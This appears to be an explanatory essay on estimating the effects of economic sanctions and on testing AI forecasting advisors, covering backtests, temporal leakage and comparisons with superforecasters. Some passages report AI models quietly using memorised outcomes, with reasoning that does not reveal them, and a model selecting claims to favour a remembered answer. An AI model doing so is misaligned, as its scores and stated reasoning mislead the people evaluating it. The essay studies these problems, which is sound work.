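Estimates of economic damage start from better data. Governments record trade every year, both before and after sanctions, and they also record it for thousands of pairs of countries that never sanctioned each other. The usual method is a two-way fixed effects regression. It gives each pair of countries its own baseline and each year a shift common to all pairs, then compares the change in trade in sanctioned pairs with the change in the rest. If trade falls by 30% in a sanctioned pair while similar pairs lose 10%, the estimated effect of the sanctions is roughly the difference. This assumes that without sanctions, trade in both groups would have changed in the same way.

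Difference-in-differences can mislead when sanctions begin at different times and their effects change over time. Suppose sanctions on country A cut its trade with the sender from 100 to 80 in the first year and to 60 in the second. Sanctions on country B begin a year later and cut its trade from 100 to 80. During B's first year under sanctions, both countries lose 20. If a regression uses A as a comparison for B, that comparison gives an estimated effect of zero for B's sanctions.

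Lifting sanctions can cause the opposite error. If the sender had lifted the sanctions on A after one year and A's trade had recovered from 80 to 100, A would have gained 20 while B lost 20, and the comparison would have put the effect on B at −40, twice the true loss. A two-way fixed effects regression combines comparisons like this with sound ones against pairs that never had sanctions, and it gives only a single estimate for the mix.

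Kwon, Nagengast and colleagues (2026), in *From Imposition to Lifting*, sort 795 sanctioned country pairs into 37 groups by the years their sanctions began and ended, estimate a separate effect for each group in each year, and average the results. They find that complete trade sanctions cut trade between sender and target by 58% while in force. The older method puts the loss at 38% on the same data. Most of the gap arises because the older method gives too much weight to cases with small effects. The rest arises because its estimate for the years when sanctions were in force is partly based on what happened after they ended.

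The corrected estimate is less precise. The standard error that Kwon and colleagues report implies a 95% confidence interval from about 19% to 78%, which includes the older estimate. We can safely say that complete trade sanctions cut trade substantially, but we can be less sure that the loss is nearer 58% than 38%. The result holds up in several checks. Trade between sanctioned pairs of countries showed no clear sign of diverging before sanctions began, and leaving out pairs that fought each other barely changed the estimate.

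After sanctions end, trade returns on average to about its earlier level. It rises above that level if the sanctions lasted six years or less, but shows little sign of full recovery if they lasted longer. The older method gives a significant average gain after sanctions end, but the new one does not.

These figures may not apply to a new case. The main sample covers only complete trade sanctions that the sender lifted within 14 years, so it leaves out the American embargo on Cuba. Complete trade sanctions are also rare now. According to Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Economic Sanctions*, they have affected less than 0.1% of country pairs since 2003, and most current sanctions do not directly restrict trade.

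Lost trade with the sender also differs from damage to the target's whole economy, because the target can trade with other countries. Iacoviello (2025), a review of the field in *International Economic Sanctions*, cites an estimate that comprehensive sanctions lower the target's GDP by about 2 percentage points a year. Such estimates are harder to defend than those for trade, because a country's growth depends on much else and senders often sanction governments already in trouble. Felbermayr and colleagues note that much of the literature has ignored how senders choose their targets.

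### Why concessions are harder

The before-and-after comparison that works for trade mostly fails for concessions. Trade has a level in every year, so a researcher can check whether trade between sanctioned and unsanctioned pairs of countries followed similar trends before the sanctions. A concession usually happens once or not at all, and by definition no target has conceded before sanctions begin, so there is no earlier trend to compare. Most unsanctioned countries are also no use as a comparison group, because nobody has demanded anything of them.

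Researchers can measure progress toward some political goals over time. One analysis covered sanctions that the United Nations, the United States or the European Union imposed between 1990 and 2021 to protect democracy or human rights. It matched each newly sanctioned country with countries that had the same sanctions record over the previous four years but were not newly sanctioned that year. It then gave more weight to the matched countries that were most similar in their coups and disputed elections, protests, civil conflict and political closeness to the West. For Burundi, which came under Western sanctions in 2015 after its president's power grab, Ethiopia and Nigeria received heavy weight and Norway almost none.

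The analysis covered 60 of the 86 times such sanctions began. On a scale of electoral democracy from 0 to 1, sanctioned countries' scores fell by 0.06 relative to the comparison group in the year sanctions began (95% interval 0.03 to 0.09), and were 0.08 lower a year later. Human rights also worsened at first, by 0.26 on a scale from about −3.5 to 5.5. That estimate is less reliable, because the two groups' human rights scores were already moving somewhat differently before sanctions began.

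If these figures are right, sanctions meant to protect democracy harm it on average, and the assumption that sanctions never backfire is wrong for at least this kind. But the figures could also be explained by the coups and fraudulent elections that lead Western governments to impose such sanctions, since these events damage democracy themselves, often in the same year. Even after weighting, the sanctioned countries had slightly more of these events. Two coups that look alike in a dataset may also differ in how ruthless the new rulers are, and Western governments may punish the more ruthless ones.

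Sanctions imposed for reasons unrelated to democracy, such as drug trafficking, showed no strong effect on it. This makes it less likely that sanctioned countries tend to decline whatever the reason for the sanctions. But the coup could still be the cause, since drug sanctions don't usually follow coups. The evidence should lower confidence that sanctions after a coup help, but it doesn't establish how much harm they do.

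### Russia since 2022

Governments usually need advice about one country, and an average across countries is little help with that, as Russia shows. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union and their allies imposed sweeping sanctions. In April 2022 the International Monetary Fund forecast that the Russian economy would shrink by 8.5% that year. The first official estimate was a fall of about 2%, and later revisions made it smaller. In 2023 the economy grew by more than 3%.

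The IMF's forecast was off by about 6 points. The IMF may have overestimated the effect of sanctions, but its forecast also depended on what it expected of oil prices, government spending and the war, and any of these could account for the error. To find the effect of sanctions, an analyst needs to know how Russia's economy would have done if Russia had fought the same war without them. A fall of 2% means that sanctions reduced growth by 7 points if the economy would otherwise have grown by 5%, but by only 3 points if it would have grown by 1%.

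War spending makes that counterfactual hard to estimate. GDP counts shells and tanks as output even though they are soon used up or destroyed in the war, so an economy can grow while households get little from it. Adjusting for the oil price creates another problem. The price rose in 2022 partly because traders feared that sanctions would cut off Russian supplies, so some of Russia's extra revenue was itself an effect of the sanctions. An analyst who adjusts for the whole rise will remove that effect from the estimate. The analyst does need to adjust for the part of the rise that had other causes, including the war itself, but no published figure cleanly separates the two parts.

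Russia also adapted by redirecting its oil exports. China and India bought 26% of its crude oil exports in 2021 and close to 75% by early 2023, according to research that Felbermayr and colleagues quote. Iacoviello adds that the milder sanctions after Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 had given it eight years to prepare, and that weak enforcement after 2022 let goods through via China, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. An advisor forecasting the damage in 2022 therefore had to predict how governments that had not joined the sanctions would behave.

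For single cases, economists often use synthetic control. They build a stand-in for the target from a weighted mix of other countries, choosing weights so that the mix closely tracks the target's economy before sanctions. The estimated effect is the gap that opens between the target and the stand-in afterwards. Suitable countries are hard to find for Russia. No unsanctioned country of similar size and dependence on oil was fighting a comparable war, so the gap would combine the effects of sanctions and war. Several natural candidates also gained or lost trade because of the sanctions, which would distort the stand-in.

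Scholars were better at forecasting the political effects. When Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, economists tended to expect that sanctions would force it out within a year, while many political scientists doubted it. The United States and its allies went to war before either forecast could be tested. Felbermayr and colleagues report that in 2022 scholars agreed almost universally that sanctions would hurt Russia's economy but would not make it leave Ukraine. Russia had not withdrawn by the end of 2025, when Iacoviello was writing.

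Sanctions almost certainly had no effect on whether Russia withdrew in those years, which is an unusually clear result for a single case. Russia did not withdraw, so sanctions cannot have caused a withdrawal. They could only have prevented one, and hardly anyone believes that Russia would have left if the West had traded with it as usual. The size of the economic damage over the same period remains in dispute.

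Most of those scholars nevertheless wanted severe sanctions. Felbermayr and colleagues explain that imposing sanctions makes later threats more believable, even if the sanctions fail, and may deter Russia or other governments from future attacks. If so, the main benefit would be preventing invasions, but a dataset of sanctions cases doesn't record invasions that never happened.

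## What can a backtest on past cases show?

Statistical studies have not produced a reliable list of what sanctions caused, so testers cannot check an advisor's causal claims against known answers. But they can compare its forecasts with what governments did. The cleanest test is to wait for new events, but that can take months or years, and by then newer models will probably have replaced the one being tested. Researchers therefore often use backtests, in which a model forecasts past events as if from an earlier date and can be scored immediately.

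### From question to score

To run a backtest, the tester picks an as-of date, gathers documents that were public before it, and excludes anything later. The tester then writes a question with a deadline and a rule for settling the answer, gives the model the question and the documents, and records the probability it returns. Since the deadline has already passed, the tester can calculate the Brier score immediately.

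Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues describe a set of 1,417 such questions, called Bench to the Future 2, in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*. One question, dated October 2025, was whether Nigeria's university lecturers would start a new nationwide strike of at least seven days before the end of the year. Their union had just begun a two-week warning strike, and its president said the next stage would be total. An agent (a model that searches and reads documents by itself) running on Claude Opus 4.6 put the chance at 72%. A stronger forecasting system put it at 30%. The union suspended its strike on 22 October and signed an agreement with the government in December, so the first forecast scored 0.72² ≈ 0.52 and the second 0.30² = 0.09.

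Liptay and colleagues attribute the error to the agent treating a bargaining threat as a commitment. At the same press conference, the union's president had said that the union would meet again before deciding on a longer strike. Expert forecasters reviewed 130 of the agent's weakest forecasts and found serious errors of strategic reasoning in 24. In these, the agent often misjudged leaders' incentives or whether leaders would do what they had announced. An advisor with this weakness would probably misread sanctions disputes too, because both sides bluff in them.

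### Questions that give away the answer

A backtest means little if there is leakage, which occurs when the model gets information about the outcome that a forecaster at the earlier date could not have had. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, show that the choice of questions alone can cause it. They imagine a time traveller from 2035 who asks someone today to predict whether humans will find alien life before 2040. If the traveller can already grade the prediction, the answer must be yes, because a "no" could not be confirmed until 2040.

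Real questions have the same flaw. In 2021 someone might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A backtest run in 2025 could include that question only if the answer was no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, could be answered without forecasting for reasons like this.

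Questions written afterwards from news reports are often worse, because newspapers mostly cover things that happened. One dataset includes a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask in October. Simple classifiers answered more than 80% of that dataset's yes-or-no questions correctly by using such patterns.

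The remedy is to use only questions for which the tester could already confirm any possible answer. For sanctions, this means asking whether a government conceded by a past date, rather than whether it will concede by 2035. But early deadlines work poorly for sanctions because some outcomes, like Taiwan's secret reprocessing, come to light only years later.

### Searches that reach past the date

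Many backtests let the model search the web with a date filter. The filter relies on when a page was first published, but publishers update old pages and surround them with new headlines. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, 2026) tested 393 settled forecasting questions with Google's filter set to the day each one opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after that day, and for 41% a page stated the answer. On DuckDuckGo the figures were 81% and 55%. A language model graded the pages on a severity scale. In a sample of 134, its grades matched those of human annotators exactly 76% of the time, and most of the others were off by one step.

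Several of their examples come from security policy. One question from November 2021 was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The filter returned a database first published in 2017 that listed launches up to 2023. Another page gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. A page can also leak information by leaving something out. A timeline of US-Iran conflict that runs to 2025 and includes no war reveals that none began before 2024.

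El Lahib and colleagues then had a model forecast 93 questions for which at least one page revealed the answer. Using only pages without leaks, the model had a Brier score of 0.242, barely better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. The leaking pages improved its score to 0.108, which would look like excellent forecasting. The average effect across all questions would be smaller, because they chose these 93 for their leaks.

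Checking every page still would not be enough, because search engines rank old pages using later data. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and limited the results to before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic. A search about a sanctioned country might likewise favour old articles about the faction that later took power.

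### Outcomes the model has already learned

Sealing the documents doesn't remove what a model learned in training. The usual safeguard is to ask only about events after the model's training cutoff, the date its training data end, but published cutoffs are approximate. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for GPT-4o, and the model normally denied knowing about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly dated the meeting to 15 November. This suggests that its training data ran past the published cutoff, but the model could have guessed the date, since newspapers had already discussed a possible visit in October.

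For older events, some testers tell the model to ignore whatever it learned after the as-of date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this instruction on nine models with 477 questions. Without it, the models did much better on events from before their cutoffs than on later ones. The instruction closed 48% of that gap overall and 91% in business, but only 33% in politics and geopolitics. They suggest that heavily reported events such as elections are harder to suppress. Under the instruction, more than 98% of the models' written reasoning did not refer to later events, so reading it would not have revealed the problem.

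Events before and after a cutoff may also differ in difficulty, so Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered those months, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September, scored 0.204 (lower is better). On questions that neither model could have seen, GPT-5.1 did slightly better. This is good evidence of leakage, although DeepSeek's later cutoff also gave it more background news about the disputes, which may explain part of the difference.

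### Why scores before and after the cutoff cannot settle it

Auditors often look for leakage by comparing a model's scores before and after its cutoff, and treat a sharp decline as a warning. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tested this check on five leading models, using only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none of the models could have memorised the answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier half of their questions than on the later half, by 0.044 to 0.061 Brier points relative to a crowd forecast, so the check would have wrongly flagged them.

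The likely reason is that training data ending in December is more informative about January than about July. Using that information is legitimate, but it produces the same decline as leakage. When Zhang and Stadie restricted all five models to the same few months, the differences between earlier and later questions shrank, and none was statistically significant.

They also prove that forecasts, outcomes, dates and a measure of each question's difficulty cannot determine how much leakage improved a model's average score. They assume that leakage never worsens this score and stops at the cutoff, but allow legitimate knowledge to vary with time in any way. Under these assumptions, the improvement could be anything from zero to the difference between the measured score and 1, the worst possible score, and adding more questions does not narrow this range.

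If a model has a Brier score of 0.12 on events before its cutoff, leakage could have improved that score by anywhere from 0 to 0.88. If we also assume that the model without leakage would have done at least as well as always answering 50%, the range narrows to 0 to 0.13. The model could still be an excellent forecaster or no better than a coin toss. The lack of a decline after the cutoff wouldn't rule out leakage either, because a change in legitimate knowledge could hide its effect. As with the success rate of sanctions, the missing information is a counterfactual, namely how the same model would have scored without having seen the answers.

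### Half a leak brings most of the gain

Even a partial memory of an outcome can improve a model's forecast. Zhang and Stadie represent this leakage as a shift towards the right answer. If h is the forecast the model would make without leakage, Y is the outcome (0 or 1) and w is the share of the answer that has leaked, the forecast becomes (1 − w)h + wY.

Suppose the honest forecast is 0.4 and the event happens.

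| Share absorbed (w) | Forecast | Brier score | Share of the maximum gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.18 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 75% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 100% |

If a model's knowledge of the outcome moves its forecast halfway toward that outcome, the error halves. The Brier score squares the error, so it falls to a quarter of what it would have been without that knowledge. In general, if the forecast moves a fraction w of the way, the score falls by w(2 − w) times its original value.

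Leakage therefore improves scores most when the outcome was surprising. A model that would have given the actual outcome a 90% chance without leakage can improve its score by at most 0.01. Russia's economy shrank by less than 5% in 2022, but a forecaster who trusted the IMF's pessimistic April forecast might have given that outcome only a 10% chance, for a score of 0.81. If leakage moved a model's forecast halfway from 10% to certainty, the model would give 55% and score 0.20. It would then appear to be good at spotting errors in the consensus on sanctions, a skill a ministry might want in an advisor.

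Zhang and Stadie checked the formula by deliberately leaking outcomes into a model's training data. They trained two copies of the model on the same text, including news-style documents about 988 past questions, except that they removed the outcomes from the second copy's documents. One document per question improved the score by about 0.01 and 64 improved it by 0.063, while questions without documents showed no gain. With 64 documents, the gain ranged from 0.010 for the easiest fifth of the questions to 0.128 for the hardest. The formula's estimates were close for most groups but too high for the hardest.

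### Measuring the leak

Zhang and Stadie estimate leakage in two ways, both using information from outside the backtest. One relies on a known training cutoff. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, whereas memorised answers stop at the cutoff, so scores that suddenly worsen at that date suggest leakage.

In the experiment with planted leaks, the score worsened at the cutoff by 0.052 for the copy that had seen the outcomes and by an insignificant 0.012 for the copy that had not. The method detected the leak but overestimated it, since the true gain averaged 0.024 per question. One reason was that 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", so the model learned to lean towards "no" and did worse on later questions. The method also provides little evidence about events long before the cutoff, which would include nearly all sanctions episodes.

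The other method compares the model with a second one that was not trained on the outcomes but whose legitimate knowledge fades at the same rate. Suppose the suspect model's Brier score worsens from 0.10 before its cutoff to 0.18 after it, while the clean model's worsens from 0.15 to 0.19 on the same questions. Fading knowledge explains the clean model's change of 0.04 and the same amount of the suspect model's change of 0.08. The remaining 0.04 is due to leakage, so the suspect model's corrected score before the cutoff is 0.14. Economists use the same difference-in-differences reasoning to study trade, and it requires an equally good comparison here. When Zhang and Stadie deliberately used an old, weak model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, as the clean one, their main estimate of leakage rose to 0.055. With a better-matched model, they found no significant leakage in any of the five models they examined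 this way.

The method could reliably detect only leaks of about 0.05 to 0.10 or more, so the five models may still have had smaller leaks, which could change the order of models on a leaderboard. The clearest sign of a possible leak was in GPT-5.5, whose scores worsened by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff relative to forecasts that earlier OpenAI models had made before the outcomes were known. But only 60 of the questions fell before the cutoff, and when GPT-5.5 was compared with other companies' models, the change was 0.034 and not statistically significant.

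### Sealed archives and filtered claims

Testers can also try to prevent leakage. For Bench to the Future 2, Liptay and colleagues saved about 10,100 web pages per question when they wrote the questions in October 2025. The agents could read only those pages.

| Agent | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.165 |

Grok was the least accurate of the four but the best calibrated, so calibration alone is a poor guide to usefulness. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a papal election with 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance of being elected is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone guess the next pope.

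A sealed archive blocks access to the live web, but a model may still have learned the outcomes in training, so a question set eventually becomes unusable for newer models. The newer Claude Opus 4.7, with a cutoff in January 2026, showed leakage on these questions, so Liptay and colleagues excluded it. A third edition has 2,386 questions from April and May 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.120 on it, the best result for a single model, but its training data run to May 2026. FutureSearch, the company behind the series, asked it about five events from that month, including the winners of the Kentucky Derby and Eurovision, and it got none right. The company found no sign that the model had learned any of the outcomes in training, but could not rule out that more recent background knowledge had helped it.

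The archives also differ in how agents search them. In the second edition, a live Google search ranked the results before the system dropped pages outside the archive, so knowledge of later events could still affect the order. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, avoid this by ranking about 20 million news pages using only what was in the archive. They tested eight models on 287 questions as of 1 July 2026. GPT-6 Astra's Brier score was about 0.21 with no documents, 0.18 with the archive and 0.17 when it could also read web pages that had passed a date check. Across the eight models, the archive alone gave about four fifths of the full improvement, so most of the improvement cannot have come from web pages that leaked later information. But on geopolitical questions, the documents helped little or made forecasts worse on average. Wang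 and colleagues think this is because early coverage of such events is largely commentary and competing predictions.

*Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) describes a trade-off between the live web, which may reveal the answer, and a frozen sample, which covers much less than an agent would normally find. *FutureSim* (2026) uses an archive of 7.36 million news articles because its developers found faults in the date filters of commercial search tools.

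Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, filter the model's reasoning instead. Their system, TimeSPEC, has the model draft a forecast with reasons, splits the reasons into single claims and checks when each claim first became public. It discards claims from after the as-of date, searches for replacements and bases the final forecast only on the claims that pass. Zhang, Chen and Stadie measure leakage by weighting each claim by how much it moves the forecast, then calculating the share of the total weight that comes from claims dated after the as-of date.

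They tested three models on 1,942 old questions, comparing TimeSPEC with ordinary date-filtered search.

| Model | Leaked share, ordinary search | Leaked share, TimeSPEC | Increase in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 13.1% | 1.8% | 0.015 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 8.9% | 1.0% | 0.004 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.7% | 0.8% | 0.003 |

In a harder test, Qwen3.5 had to rank company shares by their returns over the six months from 1 December 2019, a date before anyone knew about COVID-19. With ordinary search it scored 0.72, where random ranking gives 0.5, but 73% of its decisive reasoning came from information from after that date. TimeSPEC reduced that proportion to 12% and the score to 0.61.

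As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, TimeSPEC blocks leaked knowledge but does not remove it from the model. A model that has memorized how a sanctions dispute ended could still support the right answer by selecting only claims that favor it. If those claims were all true and old enough, a check on dates would not catch the selection.

### The trouble with sanctions cases

These methods work best on recent, obscure events, but the best-documented sanctions episodes are old and famous. Any large model's training data probably includes many accounts of Suez, the Arab oil embargo and apartheid South Africa, including what historians later concluded. If such a model forecasts the British withdrawal from Egypt "as of November 1956", its score is weak evidence of how it would handle a new dispute.

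One way around this is to train a model only on old text. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) presents models whose training data end at fixed dates, and treats their accuracy as a conservative lower bound on what is predictable without leakage. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) uses a much earlier cutoff, and mentions another family of models, Ranke-4B, with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. A model from 1913 could forecast Greece's retreat from Bulgaria in 1925 without having been trained on accounts of it, but it would also have no information about the First World War or the League of Nations. Keeping modern text out of the training data is also hard. A model that other researchers trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 still produces the phrase "Digitized by Google". Even if a historical model scored well, a ministry would learn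 little about the modern advisor it wants to use.

There are also too few cases. To compare two advisors on the same questions, a tester needs roughly (2.8 × s/d)² questions, where d is the average difference in Brier score the tester wants to detect and s is the standard deviation of that difference across questions. The factor of 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size d at the 5% significance level. The confidence intervals that Liptay and colleagues report imply that s is between about 0.16 and 0.20. With s = 0.2 and d = 0.02, the tester needs 28² = 784 independent questions.

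The classic dataset has 174 episodes, so the smallest difference a tester could reliably detect is about 0.042. The gap between the best and worst agents in Bench to the Future 2 is smaller, at 0.034. The larger dataset by Morgan and colleagues has 1,024 cases with known outcomes, but all of them began before 2006, so today's models may have read about any of them. It averages about 23 new cases a year. Collecting 784 new ones after a model's cutoff would take 34 years at that rate, or 11 years at three times that rate.

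Cases that share a cause, such as the 71 American disputes over the International Criminal Court, also provide less evidence than the same number of independent cases. With such a sample, a forecaster can outscore a better one by luck. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster in September 2024 answering questions about American policy in 2025, many of which depend on who wins the election. By answering as if one candidate were certain to win, the forecaster has about an even chance of beating a rival who gives honest probabilities. They recommend repeating a backtest from several as-of dates, so that no single event decides the ranking. For sanctions, this would divide an already small sample into smaller ones.

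Even with a thousand clean and independent episodes, a backtest would score forecasts only against outcomes that occurred. It could expose an advisor that keeps forecasting a 35% chance of concession when only 10% of sanctioned targets concede, but it could not check the advisor's claims about what would have happened without sanctions.

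## Does matching expert forecasters make an AI's causal advice reliable?

Live forecasting contests avoid the leakage that spoils many backtests, because no model can have memorised an event that hasn't happened yet. Skilled people answer the same questions, so the contests also allow a comparison with human forecasters. By late 2026 the best AI systems were about as accurate as the best human forecasters. This is good evidence that the systems forecast well, but weak evidence that they can predict the effects of a policy.

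### From chimps to superforecasters

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about where the Cold War was heading. He collected checkable predictions from a growing range of experts and waited to see which came true. He published the results in 2005. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports that the experts' predictions were barely better than random guesses.

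Some people forecast much better. Between 2011 and 2015 IARPA, a research agency for American intelligence, ran a tournament in which five teams and a control group assigned probabilities to hundreds of geopolitical questions, most with deadlines between a month and a year away. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, which recruited thousands of volunteers online. Tetlock uses the term superforecasters for people selected for their unusually accurate records in scored tournaments. Few of them advise foreign ministries, so an AI that matches them probably forecasts better than a ministry's own experts.

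### Where AI stands

The main comparison is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) describes the design. Every two weeks the institute issues 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are "dataset questions", which software generates from public data series, such as whether the Philippines will have more riots over the next few months than its recent average. The other half are "market questions" from forecasting platforms, such as whether fighting between India and Pakistan will cause at least 100 military casualties by a certain date. The two halves count equally.

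Because forecasters answer different questions, the institute adjusts their Brier scores for difficulty. It then converts them to an index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), on which a forecaster would score 100 with perfect foresight and 50 by always answering 50%.

| Forecaster (October 2026) | Index | Equivalent Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Typical superforecaster | 68.9 | 0.097 |
| Best AI system | 68.8 | 0.097 |
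| Ordinary person | 62.8 | 0.138 |

Harford, who gives these index figures, notes that a forecaster would also score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to every event on a list if all of them then happened. Even the best forecasters are closer to guessing than to perfect foresight, though nobody knows how much of their error is avoidable.

In the first ForecastBench results, published in *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024), leading models did about as well as the median of a survey of people with little or no forecasting experience. By October 2025 the best model had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published a post titled *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches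 for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. If it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, a gap as large as the observed one would arise by chance 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%.

Failing to find a difference does not prove that there is none. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data, compared each side's Brier score on market questions with that of the market price. Cassi's system beat the market price by 0.022 (95% interval 0.006 to 0.040) and the superforecasters beat it by 0.017 (0.002 to 0.035). If the two estimates are independent, the true difference could be anything from about 0.02 in the humans' favour to 0.03 in the AI's. That range includes a human lead as large as the overall one in October 2025.

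The forecasting site Metaculus compares AI systems with professional forecasters more directly by giving both the AI systems and ten of its professionals the same questions. Its head-to-head score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of the AI's probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability. In the second quarter of 2025 the AI team scored −20, which means it typically gave the true outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did. It scored −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) then reports a score of −0.26, a gap of about 0.3% that is far from statistically significant.

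In September 2026, an AI won Metaculus's seasonal cup for the first time (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026). Forecasters on the site had given a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer cup (Astral Codex Ten, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*). A cup has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a lot, but the result fits the trend.

### The dispute over parity

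Good Judgment disputes the ForecastBench result. The company sells superforecasters' services, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but some of its objections are strong. Its *Not So Fast* mainly objects that AI systems are being compared with a single past round of human forecasts. The superforecasters answered one set of questions in July 2024, and the AI systems have been answering different ones since. The institute agrees that its extrapolation between the two grows less reliable over time. It planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, and in October Harford reported that more human forecasts were still on the way.

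Dominus checked whether the humans had received a favourable mix of questions. Correcting for how certain the market was about each question changed their score by only 0.0006. This result addresses one version of the objection, but it can't show how well superforecasters would do today.

The human baseline may also have been too weak. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the superforecasters had many questions and little time, and did not work in teams. About eight people answered each question, whereas Good Judgment normally uses at least 16 and lets them update their forecasts. The Metaculus contests partly address this objection, because the professionals there can see and discuss each other's forecasts. In July, Good Judgment cited those contests as showing a large human lead. The lead was large in 2025, but in both 2026 seasons it was too small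 to distinguish from luck.

The institute values market questions because they often require judgement about new, one-off events. Good Judgment objects that some are really dataset questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo or whether July 2026 would be the warmest on record. Each description fits some of the questions. For a minister considering sanctions, the more basic problem is that the questions are about what will happen, not what a policy would change.

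The most important objection for a ministry is that the systems may be relying on market prices. ForecastBench gives forecasters the market's probability for each market question, as it stood ten days before the forecast was due. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with these prices, and that it submitted the exact price for 26 of 122 questions. Dominus found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market. None clearly beat it after allowing for the number of entries tested, and only Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close.

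The humans saw the market prices too, and at least one of them wrote that the market's 36% seemed about right. The prices therefore don't make the contest unfair, but they make both sides' scores a poor guide to unaided forecasting. When the institute ran its own basic models without the price, they scored 51.5 on market questions, barely above the 50 they would have got by always answering 50%. With the price they scored 68.1, but simply copying it would have scored 70.9. These models had no search tools, so a full system would probably lose less accuracy without the price. But few sanctions disputes have an active betting market, so a ministry should want to know how its advisor performs without one.

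### Why calibration is not enough

Suppose a test covers 100 sanctions episodes, and the target concedes in 34 of them. An advisor that forecasts a 34% chance of concession every time is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't help a minister identify which disputes are more likely to end in a concession.

The Brier score can be split into parts that separate these qualities. Group the forecasts by stated probability, so that all the 70% forecasts are together, and so on. Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probability and how often the event happened in that group. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency, here 34%. It is high when an advisor separates the cases that end in concessions from those that don't. Then:

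Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Uncertainty is 0.34 × 0.66 ≈ 0.224 for these episodes, and it is the same for every advisor.

| Advisor | Forecasts | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 34% for all 100 targets | 0 | 0 | 0.224 |
| Discerning | 70% for 40 targets, of which 28 concede; 10% for 60, of which 6 concede | 0 | 0.086 | 0.138 |
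| Overconfident | 90% for the same 40 targets, 0% for the same 60 | 0.022 | 0.086 | 0.160 |

The overconfident advisor is the worst calibrated of the three but much more useful than the constant one. A ministry that knows the overconfident advisor's record can read its 90% as 70% and its 0% as 10%, which gives the same forecasts as the discerning advisor's. No such correction can make the constant advisor's forecasts as useful, because they are the same for every target.

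A good overall score therefore shows some ability to tell cases apart, which the best AI systems have. But resolution measures how well an advisor separates sanctioned targets that concede from those that don't, not whether it knows what made them concede.

### The same score for opposite advice

Two advisors could both give a 30% chance that a target will concede under sanctions, yet disagree about the effect of the sanctions. One thinks the chance would be 10% without sanctions, so sanctions add 20 percentage points. The other thinks it would be 30% anyway, so sanctions add nothing.

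| | Optimist | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of concession with sanctions | 30% | 30% |
| Chance of concession without sanctions | 10% | 30% |
| Claimed effect | +20 points | 0 |
| Brier score if the sanctioned target concedes | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Brier score if it holds out | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The optimist and the sceptic receive identical scores in every sanctioned case, no matter how many cases are scored. But if a concession is worth $100 million and sanctions cost $5 million, the optimist's figures imply an expected net gain of $15 million from sanctions, while the sceptic's imply an expected net loss of $5 million.

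Even perfect forecasts would not make an advisor's causal advice reliable. Suppose an advisor correctly predicted, with certainty, which 30 of 100 sanctioned targets would concede. Its Brier score would be a perfect 0 whether all 30 would have conceded without sanctions or none would have.

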